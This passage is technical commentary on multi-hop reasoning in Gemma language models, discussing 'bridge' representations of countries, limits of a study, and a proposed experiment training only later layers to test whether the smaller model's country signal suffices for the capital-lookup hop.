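The study is a limited guide to Gemma because its models were small and predicting far outside the training range is unlike naming the capital of a familiar country. Also, the variable z corresponds to the rule the examples share, not to the bridge for a particular city. But Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of failure with a bridge, which their model formed correctly but couldn't use.

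The larger Gemma's cleaner bridge heads could also be partly a result of its better performance on the second hop, rather than the cause. As a model's later layers learn to find capitals from countries, training pushes the earlier layers to represent the country in a consistent form. To test this, researchers could train only the later layers of the smaller Gemma to go from countries to capitals, leaving its bridge heads unchanged. A sharp rise in accuracy would mean that the smaller model's existing country signal is clean enough for the second hop.
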